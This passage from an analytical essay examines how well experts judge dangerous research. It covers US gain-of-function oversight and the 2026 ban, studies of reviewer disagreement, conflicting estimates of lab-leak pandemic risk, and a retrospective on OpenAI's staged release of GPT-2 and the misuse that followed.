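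NIH was also badly placed to notice if those assurances proved wrong. Under federal rules, NIH monitored EcoHealth, which monitored the Wuhan institute. The U.S. House of Representatives (2024) charges that EcoHealth failed to report experiments in which a virus grew more than the grant allowed. When the Wuhan institute stopped supplying documents after the COVID-19 outbreak, NIH could not make it continue. The Biden administration suspended EcoHealth's grants in 2024.

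This is good evidence of weak oversight. But the grant counts as a miss only if the research led to serious harm, and that depends on where COVID-19 came from, which is unresolved. Many experts accept that it might have come from a laboratory accident in Wuhan. Others, such as the virologist Felicia Goodrum, consider that possible but unlikely, given the evidence that the virus spread to people from animals. Even a leak from the Wuhan institute would not show that this grant was responsible, because the institute did other coronavirus work, and NIH says the viruses studied with its money were too different from the COVID-19 virus to have been its source. If a worker caught a natural virus in a cave or a freezer room, no gain-of-function rule would have prevented it.

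None of the articles and reports GAO examined identified an illness, outbreak or pandemic that had definitely resulted from gain-of-function research of concern. GAO also interviewed eight experts with a range of views. Seven knew of no definite case, although one of them thought a laboratory accident might have caused COVID-19. The eighth said that gain-of-function research had caused the pandemic "beyond a reasonable doubt".

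A clean record would be only mildly reassuring, because so few laboratories do the riskiest work and one accident could start a pandemic. Imperiale guesses that there are perhaps a dozen such laboratories worldwide. Twelve laboratories working steadily since 2012 would have accumulated 168 laboratory-years. If each had a 1% chance of a serious accident every year (experts disagree widely about the true figure), there would still be almost a one in five chance of seeing no accidents in all that time.

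### The 2025 suspensions

By 2024 the government had accepted NSABB's main criticisms and written a broader policy. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the *New York Times* that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had wanted stricter controls for years, graded it A minus. The policy never applied to any grant. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a new policy.

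NIH then had to decide which of its current projects were dangerous. Staff at NIAID removed some projects from the list of potentially dangerous ones, but NIH's leadership put them back, and the agency paused about 40 projects. At least 22 of these were awards for tuberculosis research, according to the Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research and treatment on HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C. The group cites a *Washington Post* report that Matthew Memoli, NIH's deputy director, had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that the agency's reviewers considered safe. Memoli also gave the White House a list of 172 further awards that NIH might suspend.

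Tuberculosis was an odd target for a policy aimed at preventing pandemics, because the bacterium already infects people worldwide, spreads more slowly than flu, and usually responds to treatment. NIH had flagged twelve of the suspended awards under a part of the order about making pathogens resistant to treatment. But most of the suspended studies, the group says, used common techniques to find the genes that let the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system. Resistant strains are widespread in nature, and researchers want to understand how they work in order to beat them. Other studies on the list were designed to weaken the bacterium.

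These warnings went untested because the research was stopped, and the group has an obvious interest in getting the money restored. Still, there is a strong case that the warnings were false alarms, especially for the studies meant to weaken the bacterium. A resistant strain could harm a laboratory worker who caught it, but existing safety rules already cover that familiar danger. NIH's specialists had also reviewed some of these projects and cleared them. Any reasons Memoli had for overruling the specialists have not become public.

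### The July 2026 ban

The replacement came more than ten months late. On 20 July 2026 the United States Government (2026) issued its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research instead of sending it for review. The ban covers work with any biological agent that aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of these outcomes:

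- making the agent more harmful (this includes creating mirror organisms);
- interfering with immunity or vaccines;
- making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated.

Many ordinary experiments could fit this list, so the ban's scope depends heavily on a second condition. The work must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that overwhelms the health system, or serious losses in farming. A study of antibiotic resistance in tuberculosis might well meet the first condition but not the second. According to a footnote, officials should also weigh any contribution to new medicines against the possible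 harm, which makes it even less clear where the ban begins.

Researchers must first state in writing whether their proposal is dangerous or might be. If it might be, they and a committee of at least five people at their institution assess its risks and benefits. A single national board of government officials and outside experts then checks that the work doesn't fall under the ban. The board should normally report within 90 days, and the funding agency makes the final decision. The board can also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers said there was nothing to review. The old system had no such check on the projects NIH chose not to refer, so these audits could expose some misses.

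Researchers who break the rules can lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years. This applies even to someone who fails to recognise and report a dangerous result that nobody anticipated. Anyone who sees such a result must stop work immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. Reporting too much carries no comparable penalty, so cautious researchers will probably submit harmless projects for review or avoid the subject altogether. The new system should therefore miss fewer dangerous projects than the old one but raise more false alarms.

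Some people who wanted stricter rules are uneasy about the new policy. Lipsitch said the ways officials might apply it "range from too permissive to too restrictive", as SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports. A privately funded company can still do the banned experiments, and the government admits that it will take a new law to stop this. The ban also doesn't cover purely computational work, even the design of a new pathogen, unless it involves a foreign country or institution that the government distrusts.

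Critics on the other side think the policy is much too broad. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, believes it is meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). ASPR, the HHS office that used to coordinate the department-level reviews, defends the policy in its summary (2026), saying that one clear standard now replaces several complex and subjective ones. But the new standard seems less clear than ASPR says, because it depends on how people interpret "significant".

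Detailed guidance might settle some of this. NIH's notice to researchers, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), promised it within 120 days, by 17 November. The policy gives 120 days in one place and 180 in another, and the longer period runs until mid-January 2027. NIH does not appear to have published the guidance by early December. Researchers whose work NIH paused in 2025 can't restart their projects until the guidance is out and the national board exists.

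### Has the research delivered what its supporters promised?

The government justifies the ban by saying the benefits of this research do not outweigh its risks. Supporters have always said that it prepares the world for pandemics. In a December 2011 newspaper article, Fauci, Collins and their colleague Gary Nabel defended the ferret experiments by arguing that a dangerous virus made in a laboratory could provide important information.

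Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed agreed that gain-of-function research of concern had advanced scientific knowledge, though one of the seven called the advances incremental. Before the ferret experiments, nobody knew whether H5N1 could spread through the air between mammals. Years before COVID-19, research on bat coronaviruses showed that some could infect human cells.

The eight experts GAO consulted split evenly on whether this research had helped produce vaccines and treatments. One who thought it had said that it made it possible to grow the COVID-19 virus quickly in cells and test whether a vaccine worked. Another disagreed, saying that drug developers respond to diseases found in nature and have no practical use for the results. GAO chose only eight people, partly to get a range of views, so the split doesn't show what most scientists think. But if the research had clearly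 led to an important vaccine, the experts should have found it easier to agree.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a benefit. Sceptics in the literature GAO reviewed look for a vaccine or drug that came directly from one of these experiments, and find none. Supporters reply that basic research usually contributes less directly, as one part of what vaccine developers know. That is a fair reply, but it makes the benefit very hard to measure and leaves open whether scientists could have learned the same things from safer experiments. One report GAO reviewed says some of the knowledge could not have come from any other method, while Lipsitch has argued that safer methods could supply the information scientists want.

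Lipsitch also doubts that laboratory results reliably predict what flu will do in nature. He cites a drug-resistance mutation that badly weakened a common flu strain when virologists added it in the lab. The strain kept evolving in the wild until the same mutation became an advantage, and a resistant flu spread around the world. If a mutation's effect depends this much on the rest of the virus, a list of dangerous mutations from one strain of H5N1 may be a poor guide to the next. Kawaoka counters that his work was useful in practice, for example by showing that countries should stockpile bird flu vaccines.

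H5N1 may eventually settle part of this argument. It has spread to American dairy cattle and infected at least 41 people linked to dairy herds since 2024, and researchers are checking its genome for changes that would help it pass between people. If the virus adapts through one of the mutations found in the ferret experiments, and laboratories notice in time to contain it, supporters will have the clear example of a benefit that they have lacked. It could also adapt in some other way, as Fauci and his colleagues acknowledged in 2011.

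## Do expert reviewers agree on which research is dangerous?

In 2025, NIH's leaders and its own specialists disagreed about which tuberculosis studies were dangerous. When two qualified reviewers give opposite answers about the same project, at least one of them is wrong. We can therefore learn something about reviewers' accuracy by comparing their answers, without waiting many years to see what the research leads to.

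If two randomly chosen reviewers contradict each other on 40% of projects, one of them is wrong each time. The average reviewer is then wrong about 20% of projects, even if reviewers are always right when they agree. A panel that votes may do better than its average member, but the more its members disagree, the less reason there is to trust any one of them alone.

Experts can agree and still be wrong. In the 1930s, Rutherford, Einstein and Bohr all thought that useful atomic energy was a remote prospect at best. Some disagreements are about values, so they don't show that either reviewer has made a factual mistake. For example, two reviewers may give the same odds of an accident but differ over how much risk the public should bear.

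### Eighteen experts and four projects

Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025), in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, measured how much reviewers disagree. The projects came from iGEM, an annual competition in which student teams from around the world engineer organisms over a summer. In 2021 the researchers recruited 18 experts, who had reviewed iGEM projects or assessed dual-use research before, and 49 students who had recently competed. Each person reviewed about two projects on average, and each project received 8 to 11 expert reviews and 27 to 30 student reviews.

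The four projects were real:

- One team wanted insects to carry bacteriophages, viruses that kill bacteria, to diseased crops. Someone might use the same method to spread harmful viruses.
- Another built proteins from amino acids that living things don't normally use. This might help someone design new toxins, or order dangerous DNA without the supplier noticing.
- A third helped a fungus evade the immune system of cockroaches, as a form of pest control. The technique might also strengthen other pathogens.
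- The last engineered *E. coli* to make psilocybin, a hallucinogen that doctors are studying as a treatment for mental illness but that is illegal in many countries.

Reviewers read four to eight pages about a project and answered questions, adapted from US government guidance, about the size and likelihood of its possible harms and benefits. They then rated the overall risk of misuse from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high) and said which of eight measures the team should take, ranging from extra training to stopping the project.

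For two of the projects, the experts' ratings covered four of the five levels. Greene and colleagues had expected more agreement among experts than among students, since experts share more knowledge, but found no evidence of this. Experts gave lower ratings than students, averaging 2.3 against 2.9. Much of the gap came from the psilocybin project, which experts rated 1.8 and students 3.5, perhaps because the two groups disagreed about whether making an illegal drug counts as misuse.

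The experts disagreed even more about synthetic biology as a whole. Given the government's definition, they estimated what percentage of current work could be "dual-use research of concern", meaning research whose results someone could turn into a significant threat with little or no modification. Their answers ranged from 3% to 100%. The experts' average was 46% and the students' was 48%, but the experts' answers varied more. Greene and colleagues think the large majority of projects have little or no such potential.

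The experts also disagreed about which measures to recommend. Two experts who had reviewed the same project gave the same answer on about 60% of the measures, which is close to chance. Experts recommended about 30% of the measures on average, and two people who each picked 30% at random would agree on 58% of them, mostly measures that neither picked.

The cockroach fungus got the lowest average rating, and every expert who reviewed it would have let it continue. But iGEM considers the project a near miss. The team had built in a genetic switch to stop the fungus spreading but had not addressed misuse, and the next year iGEM added new rules on gain-of-function projects. The reviewers didn't know this. iGEM's view is a reason not to treat the experts' agreement as proof that the project was safe, although it doesn't prove that the project was dangerous.

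### Would a panel do better?

US institutions that must review dual-use research use panels of at least five people, while these experts worked alone. Groups often make better decisions than individuals because members can pool what they know, but a panel can consider an objection only if somebody raises it. Two of the eight experts who reviewed the insect project wanted the team to stop, or at least seriously consider stopping. If a quarter of all experts share that view, a random panel of five has about a 24% chance (0.75⁵) of including none of them. For the psilocybin project, which one expert in eight would have stopped, the chance is 51%. Discussion tends to make people who already agree more confident, so if no panel member objects at the start, it is unlikely that anyone will object later.

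The exact percentages are very uncertain because they come from eight people. Two out of eight is compatible with a true share of about 3% to 65%, which would put the chance of a panel having no dissenter anywhere from 85% to under 1%. Even so, similar projects may get different decisions at different universities just because different people sat on the panel.

Reviewers probably disagree less over ordinary research than they did in this study. Greene and colleagues chose borderline projects on purpose, and iGEM's rules had already excluded the most obviously dangerous work. None of the four projects would have needed a formal review under US policy. Reviewers also couldn't ask the team questions, and several complained that they lacked information. However, panels exist mainly to decide borderline cases, so disagreement about them matters most.

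Some of the remedies Greene and colleagues suggest would take little effort. Panel members could write down their opinions before any discussion, so that a confident colleague doesn't sway them. They could also state exactly what might cause harm and how, instead of giving only a score. The second suggestion seems especially useful, because a colleague from another field can check a mechanism more easily than a score. Simply making people think longer may not help, since students rated each project before and after answering the detailed questions, and on average their ratings didn't change.

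Better information won't remove disagreements about values. For those, Greene and colleagues suggest that the government set one cautious limit on acceptable risk, as US regulators do for nuclear power, though they admit that the risk of misuse is much harder to calculate than the risk of a reactor accident. They also note that if a precaution is only a small burden, reviewers can recommend it without first agreeing on how big the danger is. Nobody has yet shown that any of these changes would make reviewers more accurate. That would be hard to show because reviewers, unlike people who enter forecasting tournaments, rarely find out whether they were right.

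### Once in a thousand years or once in 33 billion

Ratings from 1 to 5 are vague, and one expert might mean by a "2" what another means by a "4". Numerical estimates avoid this problem, but the best-known attempt to estimate the danger of the ferret flu experiments produced far more disagreement.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the chance of a laboratory infection starting a pandemic. US records showed four staff infections in high-containment laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% a year. In models of flu outbreaks, one such infection had a 5% to 60% chance of spreading widely. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic per laboratory-year. Based on how many people a flu pandemic might kill, Lipsitch and Inglesby put the expected toll at between 2,000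 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

Fouchier, who had led one of the ferret experiments, replied a month later in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He argued that general accident records ignore the precautions in his Rotterdam laboratory, to which ten people had access. He started from the same records, multiplied by a series of safety factors, and concluded that a worker there would catch the virus and pass it on less than once in 33 billion years. A pandemic would be even rarer, since not every infection that spreads becomes one.

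The two estimates differ by a factor of about 40 million, even if both use the 60% figure for the chance of spread. The gap breaks down as follows, with the objections from Lipsitch and Inglesby, in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*:

| Assumption behind the 33 billion years | Lowers the risk by a factor of | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Only virus infections count, and the rate is per worker instead of per laboratory | about 14 | The total still includes time spent on bacteria, and people with access may seldom go in |
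| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs prevent infections | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccines protect the staff | about 3 | Some strains have no vaccine, and the accident records already include many vaccinated workers |
| Staff take antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | Somebody has to notice the exposure |
| Vaccinated, treated workers give off less virus | 100 | Clinical data suggest a factor of 5 to 8 |
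| Quarantine keeps exposed workers away from other people | 100 | Somebody has to notice the exposure, and it has to happen in the home laboratory |
| A virus adapted to ferrets spreads less well in people | 2 | This conflicts with the original reason for using ferrets |

Most of the gap comes from three round numbers, the 10 and the two 100s, which together lower the risk by a factor of 100,000. Fouchier gave reasons for them. For example, an adult normally meets about 100 people in five days, but a quarantined worker would meet only a partner or nobody. But he had no measurements of how well these precautions work, and he called the factor of 10 an assumption.

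Multiplying the factors also assumes that the precautions fail independently, but one mistake can defeat several of them. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed until it has spread, even the strictest quarantine can't lower the overall risk by more than a factor of ten. In three CDC incidents in 2014, staff sent out material they wrongly believed to be harmless or uncontaminated. The people who received it had no reason to take special precautions, and the safeguards in the original laboratory could not protect them.

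Fouchier also underestimated how high the infection rate could be. He reasoned that because the records showed no virus infections in 70,000 person-years, the rate must be below one in 70,000. But a somewhat higher rate could easily produce no infections in that time. The usual upper limit, at 95% confidence, is three in 70,000.

Fouchier's calculation may also be wrong, because it rests on seven uncertain assumptions. Suppose the chance of a serious mistake is only one in a million, which is lower than anyone could justify, and that if he did make one, the true risk is one pandemic in 10,000 years. That possibility alone contributes a risk of one in 10 billion a year, about three times his entire estimate.

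Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*, agreed that the factor of 10 needed more analysis, that some strains have no readily available vaccine, and that biosafety measures can't stop someone from deliberately taking a virus out of the lab. He still thought the risk was negligible and offered no revised figure.

The 33 billion years is not credible, but the other estimate may also be wrong. It relies on four infections, none of which involved a virus. Merler, Ajelli and colleagues (2013) note in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* that the same US records show 11 laboratory infections across all containment levels, none of which spread to anyone else. Lipsitch and Inglesby listed reasons why their figure might be too high, such as extra precautions and the chance that a virus that spreads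 between ferrets would spread poorly between people. They also wrote that it might be too low, because they had to divide by the years worked in all the registered laboratories, including those at other containment levels, and because some countries have laxer standards than the United States.

Newer work supports their view that one infection could easily start an outbreak. In *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026) simulated a laboratory worker infected with a virus like the original COVID-19 strain. Without routine testing, at least 50 people caught it in 42% of the simulations. Testing staff five times a week and isolating those who tested positive lowered this to between 12% and 19%, a reduction by a factor of about 2 to 3.5, far less than a factor of 100. COVID-19 is hard to contain because people spread it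 before they feel ill, and the simulated workers, unlike those in Rotterdam, did not quarantine after a known exposure.

NIH paid for a more thorough estimate. The consulting firm Gryphon Scientific won a $1.1 million contract to assess the risks and benefits, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. Gryphon separately modelled the chances of an infection outside containment and of the outbreak escaping local control, and the consequences. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) reports Gryphon's estimate as a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that an accident in this kind of research in the United States would cause a pandemic.

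Gryphon Scientific's estimate is one pandemic every 1,000 to 50,000 years for the whole country, not for each laboratory. If ten American laboratories did such work, the method used by Lipsitch and Inglesby would give a risk of 0.1% to 1% a year, which meets Gryphon's range at 0.1%. Gryphon's estimate is therefore lower than the critics' but vastly higher than Fouchier's. Its highest figure is 50 times its lowest, and Gryphon lacked so much basic data on accidents that it was more confident about which experiments were riskier than about the absolute risk of any of them.

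The disagreement changes the decision about whether to do the research. An expected toll of even 2,000 deaths a year would be very hard to justify for one laboratory's research. On the Rotterdam figures, even a pandemic that killed 1.4 billion people would add less than one expected death every 20 years. So few laboratories do such experiments that a clean safety record can't easily show which estimate is closer to the truth. Whether the ferret work was too risky to do therefore remains unresolved.

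### Why do journals and funders flag so little?

Reviewers have flagged almost no research in practice, even though people who disagree this much might be expected to flag a lot, if only by mistake. Rappert reports that the American Society for Microbiology sent only 3 of 16,000 manuscripts for extra security review after its journals adopted guidelines in 2003. Between 2005 and 2008, the Nature Publishing Group identified 28 of its 74,000 biology submissions as having dual-use potential and rejected none of them for that reason. The Wellcome Trust, a large British research funder, flagged two applications between 2009 and early 2014 and turned both down on scientific grounds.

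These rates are about 0.02% and 0.04% for the two publishers, while the experts in the iGEM study thought, on average, that 46% of synthetic biology could be of concern. The figures are not directly comparable, because journals handle many papers on other subjects and an editor deciding whether to call in a security reviewer probably applies a stricter standard than someone answering a survey. But a gap of more than a thousandfold is hard to explain by these differences alone.

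One explanation is that dangerous papers are rare. Most biology offers little to an attacker, and someone who wants to cause harm usually has easier options than reproducing the latest research. The director of NIAID reportedly said that NIH had never concluded in hindsight that it should not have funded or published one of its studies. This is weak evidence, since NIH was judging its own decisions and misuse may take years to appear.

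The other explanation is that reviewers miss the danger. Many systems rely on researchers to flag their own work, but surveys suggest that few researchers know much about misuse, and those who know about it have a reason to keep quiet. Reviewers usually look at one paper at a time, and since each adds only a little to published work, none seems dangerous on its own. They also tend to assume that research will be beneficial but demand evidence that it is risky. Rappert notes that, according to the mousepox researchers, other work before and after their famous paper also showed how to make viruses deadlier but drew little reaction.

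Scientists may also deal with some dangers before journal editors see them. In a 2007 survey of American scientists, nearly one in six said they had changed their research in some way because of worries about bioterrorism. Only 16% of those contacted completed the survey, and worried scientists were probably more likely to answer, so the true share may be much lower. In 2013, researchers who had discovered a new botulinum toxin consulted government agencies and decided to withhold its genetic sequence until an antitoxin existed. The journal agreed to print the paper without the sequence.

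The flagging rates can't show which explanation is right. If one manuscript in 10,000 were dangerous, the Nature Publishing Group would have received about seven. It could have caught all seven among its 28 flags, with 21 false alarms, or it could have missed all seven. To find out, independent specialists would have to review a random sample of the papers that nobody flagged. The audits allowed under the July 2026 policy could do something like this for American grants. But if the auditors disagree as much as the iGEM experts did, their verdicts won't show how many dangerous projects the first reviewers missed.

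## Was OpenAI right to hold back GPT-2?

Journals rarely say which papers worried them, so outsiders can't check their judgments. OpenAI's judgment about GPT-2 is much easier to check, because the company published its warning and people have now had seven years to misuse the model. OpenAI issued the warning in February 2019, withheld the full model while it watched what people did with smaller versions, and released the full model that November.

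### What OpenAI predicted

GPT-2 learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Given a few opening lines, it could continue in the same style for a page or more. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it wrote reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus. It did worse on technical subjects and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

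The announcement listed four ways in which people might misuse such models:

- to generate misleading news articles;
- to impersonate others online;
- to automate abusive or fake posts on social media;
- to automate spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money).

OpenAI gave no probabilities or dates, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for its predictions. It also allowed for "other applications we can't yet anticipate", which no outcome could contradict. But the four uses it named are specific enough to check.

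OpenAI was fairly confident that people could use language models to do harm, but much less confident that withholding GPT-2 would change the outcome. It called the decision an experiment and said it did not know whether it was the right one. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give people time to discuss the implications. In a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, OpenAI staff and others had already asked whether researchers should delay publishing some findings.

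### Four releases in nine months

In February OpenAI published a technical paper and a small version of GPT-2, and promised to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it announced a staged release, which means making a model available in steps while watching for harm. The steps went by the number of parameters, the values a model adjusts as it learns:

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size |
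|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

OpenAI also gave selected researchers access to the larger versions before releasing them to the public. Four universities and institutes studied whether people believed GPT-2's text, whether software could detect that text, whether extremists could use the model, and how biased it was. In August, OpenAI said that worrying findings from a partner, or malicious use of the half-size model, could still change its plan to release the full-size one.

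### What did OpenAI find?

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University tested whether readers believed articles written by GPT-2. In one group, 72% found them credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. However, a person had selected some of the samples, to imitate how disinformation campaigns work. The result is therefore better evidence of what GPT-2 could do with a human editor than of what it could do on its own at scale, which was OpenAI's main worry.

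A later Cornell survey asked people to rate the credibility of text from three sizes of GPT-2. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72, and the full model 6.91. In November OpenAI said the small gain from the last step made it more inclined to release the full model. This was reasonable, but it shows a weakness of staged release. Most of the gain had come in the previous step, when OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model despite saying that the first Cornell results made it "more cautious". A company that compares each model only with the one it has just released can approve a series of small increases in capability without ever deciding whether the total increase is safe.

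OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full GPT-2 model's output, but OpenAI thought a practical system might need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. The difference matters because most posts online are not from GPT-2. Suppose a website has a million posts, 1% of them machine-written, and the detector catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the human ones. It would catch 9,500 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 49,500 human ones. OpenAI also found that larger models' text was harder to detect, and that fine-tuning a model (training it further on chosen examples) made detection less accurate.

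The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and got it to write propaganda for each ideology. This showed that extremists could use the model this way, but not that they would want to. Extremist groups already have people who write propaganda, and the experiment didn't show that GPT-2 would do it better or more cheaply.

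OpenAI also found no one misusing GPT-2. People had discussed using it for spam and phishing, but OpenAI saw no code or instructions for doing so, and no actual cases. In November it concluded that there was "no strong evidence of misuse so far". On the three-stage test for misuse, GPT-2 was a plausible tool for propaganda and performed fairly well with human help, but had no known malicious users.

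The evidence was weaker than it sounds. OpenAI had been watching models that were at most half the size of the one it was about to release, and the half-size model had been public for less than three months. Since nobody could reliably detect GPT-2's text, a careful spammer might have gone unnoticed. But the smaller models weren't hard to misuse. In May the programmer Adam King had put them on a website where anyone could try them, and still no misuse campaign came to light.

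### How much time did withholding buy?

By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Most of them cooperated. Hugging Face, a company that develops language software, chose not to release a large version. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a similar model specialised in fake news, and at first withheld its larger versions. The Israeli company AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter model, and the chipmaker Nvidia trained one with 8.3 billion parameters but did not publish it.

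OpenAI could not count on everyone else to hold back. In June Connor Leahy, a student in Germany, announced that he had reproduced the full model using free computing power from Google, and that he planned to publish it. He had overestimated his success. On a standard test of predicting the last word of a passage, where lower scores are better, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and his model scored 109.47. In *Addendum*, Leahy blamed "rookie mistakes" in his evaluation and guessed that his model was less dangerous than even the smallest GPT-2. By then he had also talked to OpenAI and a safety researcher and decided not to publish, because he didn't want to undermine an early attempt to make caution normal.

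In August, two master's students at Brown University released their own version of GPT-2 for anyone to download. They adapted the code that the Grover team had published, and their model did about as well as GPT-2 on most tests. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that the pair had no previous experience with language models, and that training from scratch with their code used about $50,000 worth of computing. The software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model of its own in September.

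Withholding therefore kept a model of this quality from the public for about six months. OpenAI held back its own version for nearly three more months, which can't have achieved much.

Even the six-month delay probably didn't stop many people. A government that wanted to flood social media with propaganda could easily have spent $50,000 and hired two competent programmers to train a similar model, while many small-time fraudsters wouldn't have known how to use the model's parameters. The delay mattered only to people who could run the model but couldn't train it, probably a small group in 2019.

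Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director when it held back GPT-2, wrote in his newsletter *Import AI* in 2024 that people had wanted to prove OpenAI wrong, and that there might have been fewer replications if it had simply released the model. This fits what several of the replicators said. But immediate release would have meant no delay, so Clark's suspicion is mostly relevant to what happened afterwards. By the end of 2019 the public had several models like GPT-2, and more people knew how to build them.

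A longer delay would have failed anyway because training costs were falling. Clark doubled the estimated price of training GPT-2, to be careful, and got $100,000 for 2019 and $500 for 2024. Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, pointed to instructions that let anyone with a rented server train the smallest version in an hour and a half.

### Publicity stunt or useful practice?

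Many AI researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating. GPT-2 used much the same methods as earlier models, with more data and computing power, and it was unclear why this one should be too dangerous to share. Some called the decision a publicity stunt. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, was more polite. He applauded the attempt at a gradual release but doubted that "all the fanfare was warranted", as MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reports. (The headline suggests how much fanfare there was.)

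GPT-2 could do something no earlier model could, even though its methods were not new, and a spammer cares only about what a model can do. In The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), Eric Zelikman, then a Stanford student, answered the claim that GPT-2 was nothing new. On the last-word test, where lower scores are better, the best previous score was 99 and GPT-2's was 8.6, while people score between 1 and 2.

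Critics also said that secrecy harmed research. Vanya Cohen, one of the two Brown students, argued that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because language models were the best tools for spotting their own output. But researchers could build detectors without the full model. In May OpenAI had published about 250,000 samples of text from each size of GPT-2, including the sizes it was withholding, and its own detector was a different language model trained on such samples. Researchers did need the full model to study how well detection worked after it was fine-tuned, and only OpenAI's chosen partners had access to it.

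Holding back the full model also meant losing some of its benefits. Nick Cammarata, an OpenAI researcher, said he was sad for the people who might have built applications or companies on it. The loss looks small, since developers had to wait only nine months and had smaller versions in the meantime. They used those to build tools such as one that completes computer code and another that helps with grammar.

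The best defence of the decision is that it set a precedent for more powerful models, whether or not GPT-2 itself was dangerous. Zelikman called the model "a good toy example" and thought researchers should start arguing about publication while the stakes were low. Clark said at the time that anyone who hoped to build much more powerful AI would need past cases to learn from, and that OpenAI was creating one. The question of whether to release a model later came back with much higher stakes, most notably when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview.

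From holding back GPT-2, OpenAI learned that it could get several competitors to cooperate, at least for a few months, but that it couldn't control students with free computing power. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that some experts still recommended staged release four years later. Holding back a model delays access to it only if the company can keep it secure, and the paper also describes a case where that failed. In 2022 Stability AI first let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service, but someone leaked the model itself 12 days later.

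But practising on a fairly harmless model may make people take the next warning less seriously, because they heard a loud one and then saw nothing happen. Clark himself now advises anyone who breaks with a field's norms because of an imagined future to "expect a counterreaction". Nvidia engineer Chip Huyen's view seems about right. She thought staged release did little good for GPT-2, since the work was so easy to replicate, but might set a useful precedent.

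Zelikman also hoped the delay would give lawmakers time to respond, and OpenAI did testify to Congress about synthetic media in June 2019. Still, it is hard to name a defence in place in November that would not have worked in February. The main technical defence was the detector, which OpenAI didn't think was accurate enough to work alone.

### Did the predicted misuse arrive?

Clark's answer in 2024 was "Absolutely", with a large qualification. He said that all the uses OpenAI listed in 2019 had happened, both the malicious ones and harmless ones such as writing assistants, but that they "mostly happened with significantly better AI systems that came out far later". He also thought the harm had so far been less significant than he and his colleagues had expected. In 2019 Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group fast.ai, had warned that people could already fill Twitter, email and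 the web with plausible text that "would drown out all other speech". Five years later, Clark thought the internet still had its integrity.

Clark gives three reasons why the forecast went wrong on timing and scale. First, OpenAI's staff had asked what an evil version of OpenAI would do with the technology, but few groups have that much skill and money. Second, large-scale misuse required products that anyone could use, such as ChatGPT, which appeared in late 2022. Abuse of image generators likewise rose once simple websites and apps existed. Third, OpenAI had tested too few of its predictions. It had data on whether readers believed fake news articles, but it had run no experiment on impersonation.

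It also missed what Clark considered probably the most disruptive use of language models by 2024, which was generating masses of low-quality text to make money online. Most people doing this weren't trying to deceive voters or steal passwords, so a list of malicious uses was unlikely to include them. The American encryption analysts had made a similar mistake.

Clark's review is useful partly because he was criticising a forecast he had helped to write. He had some incentive to say its predictions came true, but none to say they came true late and mattered less than he had feared. However, he gives no figures for any of the four misuses. A threat report that counted the campaigns found so far would be better evidence of how common the misuses are, though it would leave out any campaigns that nobody noticed.

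His judgment of severity is also the part most likely to be out of date. Since 2024, language models have become far more capable and much cheaper, and they can now carry out long tasks as well as write text. Fraud that required a patient human in 2024 may now take much less human effort. These changes also make it even less likely that anyone would choose GPT-2 to commit fraud.

### One model and a research direction

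For GPT-2 itself, the warning looks like a false alarm. After OpenAI released the full model, the feared wave of misuse did not follow, and nobody had built a defence that would explain why. Some misuse may have gone undetected, but criminals had little reason to keep using GPT-2 once much better models were available.

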